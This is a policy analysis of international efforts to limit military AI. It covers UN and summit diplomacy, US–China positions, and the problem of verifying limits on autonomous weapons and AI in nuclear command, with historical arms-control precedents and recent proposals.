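According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law in October 2023, and Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". That deadline has effectively passed, and negotiations have not begun. The new target is 2028, and the resulting document may not be binding.

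### Voluntary texts outside the UN

The United States took a different approach under Biden, announcing the Political Declaration at the Hague summit on responsible military AI in February 2023 and issuing the final version that November. Governments that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators to avoid automation bias, and test systems thoroughly. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version called for human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final one does not.

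These commitments resemble the Pentagon's own rules, so the United States had little to change. Most of them would have been acceptable to China too, since it calls for testing, lawful use and human control in its white paper. China probably objected because the text was American, and other countries could endorse it but had limited power to shape it.

The summits, known as REAIM, gave China a larger role. China and the United States both endorsed a short call to action at The Hague that set few specific limits. China did not endorse the more detailed text offered at Seoul a year and a half later, and neither country endorsed the principles presented at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña endorsed the 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,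 described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will accept none.

Support had fallen by about 40% since Seoul, even though the text was still voluntary. The American absence probably made it easier for other countries to stay out, but some may have wanted fewer limits while they were rearming. Neither of the two largest military powers joined, so the A Coruña principles mostly bind countries that were already inclined to follow them, and only politically.

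### The dispute over forums

China favors the UN because every country can take part. A rule on autonomous weapons would affect the countries likely to be attacked with them as well as those that make them, and most of the likely targets were not consulted on the Political Declaration. If a few technologically advanced states write the rules for everyone, the rules may also protect those states' lead. Many developing countries agree, whatever they think of Chinese weapons.

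The UN forums China prefers offer it more than openness, since it has a veto in both the CCW and the Security Council. It has no veto in the General Assembly, and it abstained when the Assembly took up autonomous weapons. So far, its preference for universal bodies has been strongest where it can block the outcome.

The American case for smaller groups is that partners can agree quickly on useful practices without giving Russia a chance to weaken the text, a problem seen at the Geneva conference. A voluntary declaration can also spread, as the Political Declaration did from a few dozen countries to 58 within a year. But it does not restrain rivals who refuse to join, and those are the rivals American commanders worry about. The Trump administration has kept Biden's distrust of UN rules and largely lost interest in the smaller groups as well, as A Coruña showed.

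China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and China launched in Shanghai a year later. Its stated aims are to encourage cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, and coordinate rules on AI. These aims are civilian, and there is no sign that its remit includes military AI. China has put its proposals on weapons to the CCW and the Assembly instead. The organization may help China win votes there from countries that benefit from its training courses, but joining it does not commit a country to any limit on its forces.

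The UN similarly separates civilian from military AI. The scientific panel on AI and the annual dialogue on AI governance that the General Assembly created in 2025 cover only non-military uses. As a result, the bodies with the most expertise on advanced AI don't discuss weapons, while the CCW discusses autonomous weapons but doesn't adequately address software that advises commanders.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research is trying to fill part of this gap. In October 2026 it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, as part of a centre it had opened that summer. Its director, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers had helped fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). So the United States has helped fund a permanent UN centre on military AI, although it opposed three days of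 UN talks on the subject. These positions are consistent if Washington objects to UN authority but not to UN research. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and the centre's guidelines for industry will be voluntary, which may be why all five contributed.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Groups of willing states have done so before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW had failed to produce them. In 2017 a conference convened by the General Assembly also adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 74 states had joined by October 2025. The United States, China and Russia have joined none of the three treaties.

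The mine ban still had some effect on countries outside it, because it made the weapon disreputable and reduced the trade. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise because they are harder to recognise than mines. An autonomous drone may look the same as one flown by a pilot. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, and 19 states abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution supporting it. Countries that feel threatened by Russia may be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons if Russia keeps its own.

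Supporters could ask the Assembly to open negotiations, which it could do by majority vote. The United States would almost certainly vote against doing so. China would face a harder choice, because the talks would be held under the UN and open to every country, as China says it wants, but China would have no veto over the result.

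## Whether limits on military AI could be verified and kept

If the United States and China both accepted a limit on military AI, each would want to know whether the other was keeping it, though governments often settle for very little assurance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. A limit on military AI might therefore have to last with little or no inspection, which would be much easier for some limits than for others.

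### The argument for an agreement

The case for an agreement rests on four premises:

1. Both governments would be better off if both held back than if neither did.
2. They can define the limit clearly enough to know what would break it.
3. Each can detect the other's breaches, or neither has much reason to commit one.
4. The agreement can last while the two armed forces compete for an advantage.

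All four have to hold for the same limit, so the argument may work for nuclear launches and fail for drones.

The main reason to doubt that both sides would gain from limits is that armies rarely give up weapons they expect to need. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the major powers have given up only chemical weapons, which are less useful to them. Many officers expect AI to be very useful. This is an objection to limiting military AI as a whole, but narrower limits could still benefit both sides. Neither country gains when a faulty drone hits the other's destroyer or when a false alarm signals a nuclear attack. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that rivals may both want warning of each other's largest AI projects if neither can be sure that a lead would last.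 That uncertainty is realistic because Chinese companies are close behind American ones.

Defining the limit is difficult because governments have no shared meaning for terms such as "human control", as SIPRI found, and vague limits are easier to evade. Before the First World War, European states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915, at Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording allowed. Negotiators can reduce this problem by banning an action instead of a technology. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. Two governments could likewise agree that no computer may originate a nuclear launch order, without defining AI. Lamberth and Scharre found that states at war have kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which counts against any limit that depends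 on an "appropriate" level of judgment.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect missile silos being built, but not what a computer is doing, and a determined adversary could disguise the purpose of its code from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. Lin is probably right about most uses of AI. But a limit needs verification only where countries are tempted to cheat, and Lin also writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons.

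Competition could still destroy an agreement that both sides had kept for years. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing but signing nothing, because a partner can leave a treaty and build without limits, or stay in it and cheat. It illustrates the first danger with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited five powers' battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was soon building the largest battleships in history. Yet the treaty had held back an expensive race for more than a decade, and the notice period gave the other powers two years to prepare. A partner's departure would do more harm under a limit on frontier AI, where a few months might matter, than under a rule each side would want to follow anyway.

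Restraint can also end by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. AI systems fail in ways their makers don't expect, so an agreement would need a way for one side to explain a failure before the other retaliated, such as the planned incident channel.

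### How much detection an agreement needs

An example with invented numbers shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. A side that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets 4 if nobody notices, and 1 if the other side notices and responds. If the chance of detection is *p*, a breach is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, or 4 − 3*p*. This is less than 3 only if *p* is greater than one third, so inspections could deter cheating even if they missed most breaches.

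That result depends on a firm response. If the other government only complains, and a side that is caught still ends up with 2.5, the chance of detection has to exceed two thirds. False accusations also weaken the agreement. Suppose monitors accuse an innocent side 10% of the time, and the accusation harms it as much as being caught would. Compliance is then worth only 2.8, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40%.

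Inspectors must also find violations early enough to matter. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". If inspectors find half of all violations, but half of those too late, they find only a quarter in time, which is below the one third needed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. In its model, the payoff is 2.5 for restraint, 3.2 for an unanswered breach and 1 for a detected one, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheated anyway would still escape timely detection about two times in three. A government unwilling to accept that risk would need much more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

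In Gan's model, the agreement becomes harder to maintain over time because computing power keeps growing while AI models do not advance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but two years later it would need less than six. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would join. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But the model suggests that an inspection schedule that is adequate in the first year may not be in the third.

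Letting a machine decide on nuclear war is different because it may be worth less to a government than restraint, even if nobody finds out. Suppose it is worth 2.5. The government saves a few minutes but runs a greater risk of starting a war by mistake, and its leader gives up the most important power of the office. The government would therefore keep the limit without inspectors. This could change if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though it reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

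The table applies the same method to six possible limits. In every row, restraint has a payoff of 3 and a detected breach has a payoff of 1. The payoffs for undetected breaches are guesses meant to show the ranking, and readers can change any they disagree with.

| Limit, from easiest to hardest to keep | Undetected breach pays | Detection needed | Likely chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine decides on a nuclear launch | 2.5 | None | Close to zero |
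| Uncrewed ships and aircraft keep a set distance from the other side's forces | 3.3 | Over 13% | High, since the other crew sees the approach |
| People check every missile warning against a second source | 3.2 | Over 9% | Close to zero |
| No undeclared AI training above a set size | 5 | Over 50% | Moderate for the largest sites |
| A person approves every drone attack | 5 | Over 50% | Low during a war, better afterwards |
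| Officers take enough time over each target on a list | 4 | Over 33% | Close to zero |

The limit on missile warnings is a borderline case. Outsiders couldn't detect a breach, but leaders have little temptation to break the limit, and would have none if they came to see unchecked warnings as a danger to themselves. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise imitates every sensor at once. Only someone who could look beyond that data would have realised the warning was false. Explaining cases like this to Chinese and American officers might improve compliance more than inspections would.

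### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty had to distinguish the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so a neutron detector could tell them apart (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguished permitted from prohibited computation.

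Suppose an air force has a drone that will not fire until it receives a code from its operator. An inspector reads the software, watches a test and certifies the drone as supervised. The next day, a technician uploads software that lets the onboard computer supply the code. The drone is now autonomous, though its camera, radio, engine and warhead are unchanged. The air force could convert a thousand drones this way overnight, while building a thousand missiles would take years. It could also wait until a war began, so even an honest peacetime inspection would give little evidence of how it would use the drones in combat.

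Even reading the software may not be enough to verify a limit, because engineers often can't explain why a machine-learning system behaves as it does. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability research does not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

With decision-support systems, an inspector would also have to examine how people behave. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues, drawing on a Military Times investigation, attribute the strike to outdated data in the Pentagon's Maven system, which still listed the school as a military compound, and to people who deferred to the system. An inspector who checked only whether people had taken part would probably have confirmed that they had, without learning that they had deferred to the system.

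### Methods of checking, and their gaps

Since nobody can reliably certify a drone beforehand, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes checking logs after attacks. The control station would record what the operator saw and ordered, with a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the drone would keep its own record. A computer would reduce each record to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash, so an international body could collect hashes without learning military secrets. Months later, it would choose some attacks, ask for the full records and check that they produced the same hashes.

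Such logs would show whether an operator was present, and the video would also show if that person approved twenty targets in a minute. But the logs would miss any attack that the army failed to record, and a government could refuse to hand over embarrassing logs. Jamming is also a problem, because the drone has to store proof that it was in contact with the control station when it attacked, and it can't do so if the enemy has cut the link. In effect, Altmann's scheme would prohibit drones from attacking after they lose contact, and the ability to do so is one of the main things armies want from autonomy.

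Wreckage can provide evidence outside the attacker's control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining captured drones and observing how drones behave in battle. A drone that couldn't receive commands probably acted autonomously. One without a specialised AI chip probably didn't, though having such a chip proves little. Hundreds of drones reacting to events together, or faster than people could, would also raise suspicion of autonomy. However, a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a swarm may be following routes that someone programmed before take-off.

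In a test demonstration, a government could fly its drone in front of foreign observers, cut the radio link and let them watch it return home. This would prove that the drone can obey the rule and could help engineers find faults, but it wouldn't prove that the drones in storage run the same software. To narrow that gap, Mittelsteadt suggests a partial inspection, in which inspectors would see only the part of the system that releases the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. If an instruction could come from a part they weren't allowed to examine, they would assume that AI might have sent it. They could also record a hash of the approved code and check the installed code against it at later visits, but an army could run different code between visits and restore the approved version before they arrived.

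**Limits built into hardware** are harder to reverse. An army could store a weapon's firing rules in memory that nobody can rewrite, so changing them would mean replacing a part. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting tamper-resistant devices in weapons to check or enforce a rule. If a device only checks, its owner can stop the checking at any time and break the rule. If it enforces the rule, the limit could hold during a war, but few commanders would willingly accept a component that can stop their weapons from firing, especially if the enemy might learn to trigger it.

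The two governments could also ban a whole class of weapon regardless of its software. During the Cold War, some treaties limited all missiles of a certain type because nobody could verify from a distance which ones carried nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre apply the idea to small armed drones. A ban would be easy to understand and much easier to check than a rule about autonomy, but it would prohibit even drones that people steer by hand. Both armed forces are buying small drones in large numbers, so neither government is likely to accept it.

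**Limits on deployment** restrict where a weapon may go, and satellites and radar can often show where it is. For example, an agreement might require armed uncrewed boats to stay ten kilometres from the other side's warships. A warship's crew would easily notice a boat that came too close, whatever software it was running. But tracking a weapon's location doesn't reveal what happens out of sight, including how officers choose targets and how a warning centre processes its data.

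Monitoring **large computing sites** would address the most capable AI models. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Their operators could also supply tamper-evident records of how they used the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a secret site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure rests on a single study, which doesn't establish whether outsiders could detect a smaller site. Concealment needs more research.

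Even perfect monitoring of these sites would miss most autonomous weapons, because a drone's targeting software can run on a chip inside the drone. An army could also adapt an existing model with far less computing power than it took to train. Some models give better answers when they spend longer on each problem, which involves no new training run to declare. And as training becomes more efficient, a run below the threshold may produce a model that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

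Better monitoring also reveals more secrets. From records of chip use, a rival could learn how quickly a country can expand its computing power and which sites do military work. In Daley's account, fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Critics at home then use those doubts to demand still more access. Daley proposes building systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected country verify what the inspectors took away, but nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a hostile government.

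For now, verification would have to combine several imperfect methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how to layer them, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technical tools that don't yet work. In the illustrative example above, three independent checks that each had only a 15% chance of catching a breach would together have about a 39% chance, just enough to deter it. But a single set of false records might get past all three, leaving the chance near 15%.

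### What older agreements suggest

In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in Beijing that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. A missile's target is mostly data, and a crew can load a new one quickly, so neither government could verify the promise. This makes it a close precedent for a limit on software. China still cited the promise in 2025. It has lasted because keeping it requires almost nothing of either country and nobody can prove a breach. It may make an accidental launch less deadly, but it hasn't stopped either country from preparing for nuclear war with the other. A nuclear AI statement could be more valuable because it would give officials a reason to refuse a dangerous project before anyone built it.

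American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two governments agreed that their captains would keep clear of each other, stop aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks and use common signals. The agreement didn't limit the number or type of ships. It needed no inspectors because crews could see and photograph breaches against them, and officers from both navies met every year to review the complaints. Dangerous encounters became less frequent but didn't stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

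This is the best precedent for drones that operate near the other side's forces. A navy could keep its algorithms secret and promise only that an uncrewed boat would signal, turn away or stop at a certain distance. Repeated breaches would be hard to dismiss as accidents. Officials could build on the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that the American and Chinese armed forces agreed on in 2014 and 2015. But China broke off maritime safety talks, along with other military contacts, in 2022. The American and Soviet navies benefited from meeting regularly even when relations were poor.

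The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

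Inspectors enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention would have faced much the same problem as inspectors of military AI, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, after years of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Most members have apparently kept the convention anyway, because they saw little use for the weapons. The Soviet leadership did see a use and broke the treaty, which provided no means of detecting violations. Countries would probably also cheat on a ban on drones that attack without human approval, because such drones are useful to them. They should be more willing to keep a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, since they have little reason to want that.

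Negotiators have sometimes saved an agreement by dropping the part they couldn't verify. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty that followed banned all tests except those underground. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, stresses that this treaty and the first Moscow–Washington hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Chinese leaders have had no comparable crisis with the United States, which may help explain their scepticism about arms control.

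### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The easiest step for Trump and Xi would be a joint nuclear statement repeating the Lima promise under their own names. American and Chinese institutions have both supported building on that promise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed an official dialogue on military AI as the next step. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, favour deepening the principles the two countries already share, because mutual distrust and the difficulty of verification hinder anything more concrete. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, wants people to keep control of both authorising and executing a nuclear launch, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) he sees a growing international consensus on this.

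A better statement would add that people will check missile warnings against a second source. This might fit China's position on openness. China's State Council Information Office argued in its white paper that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. A promise about how officers handle a warning is a policy, and China could announce it without revealing where its radars are or how well they work.

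Specialists disagree about whether China is ready to go further on arms control. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) cites the Tsinghua professor Wu Riqiang, who thinks China may become more willing to reduce nuclear risks as it gains confidence that its arsenal could survive an attack. Clarke (2025), an Australian scholar, suggests China may consider arms control with the United States only once it has at least reached parity. In either case, a statement about AI would be easier to agree on than a limit on warheads, because it wouldn't fix the size of any country's arsenal.

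Rules for encounters between autonomous systems would be the next easiest. Lamberth and Scharre proposed an agreement for uncrewed vessels, modelled on the 1972 one. In May 2026, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the two presidents to agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. The main obstacle is political. Rust explains that American officials want guardrails for a crisis, while Chinese officials would rather remove what they see as its causes. Beijing considers American patrols, which the rules would make safer, one of those causes.

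Others want the bilateral AI dialogue to have more ambitious goals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls both plans too ambitious for the next phase. That seems right for McGuire's plan, since China would regard limits on its models as arms control and methods for verifying them are immature. Triolo's red lines could be useful even without inspectors if they covered acts the victim would notice, such as an AI agent breaking into a military network. But the victim might struggle to determine who sent the agent.

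Supporters of a slowdown in frontier AI have the hardest case to make. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress called on the two governments to discuss the idea. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a more detailed proposal, Plan A, which Gan describes. Under it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The five-year pause is far longer than the 19 months that Gan's example could sustain, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or benefits large enough to sustain it. The pause also wouldn't directly stop either army from putting existing AI into drones.

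A treaty on autonomous weapons has the support of the most governments, but few of the countries whose weapons matter most are among them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that count in November 2026, midway through the Geneva conference, which ended without treaty negotiations. Wan and colleagues think that willing states should copy the process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The states that negotiated that ban agreed on a goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no country had a veto, and included campaigners. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since.

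A treaty like this couldn't assure the United States or China that the other had kept its drones under human control. But its members could test the verification methods that larger powers say are impossible or too intrusive. They could fit their own drones with Altmann's recorders, let another member demand the logs of a few attacks in an exercise, and measure how often that member caught a violation and what secrets it learned. Scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before governments adopted many of their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter cycles of this work for AI, and would begin with national or unofficial trials that need no agreement between Washington and Beijing.
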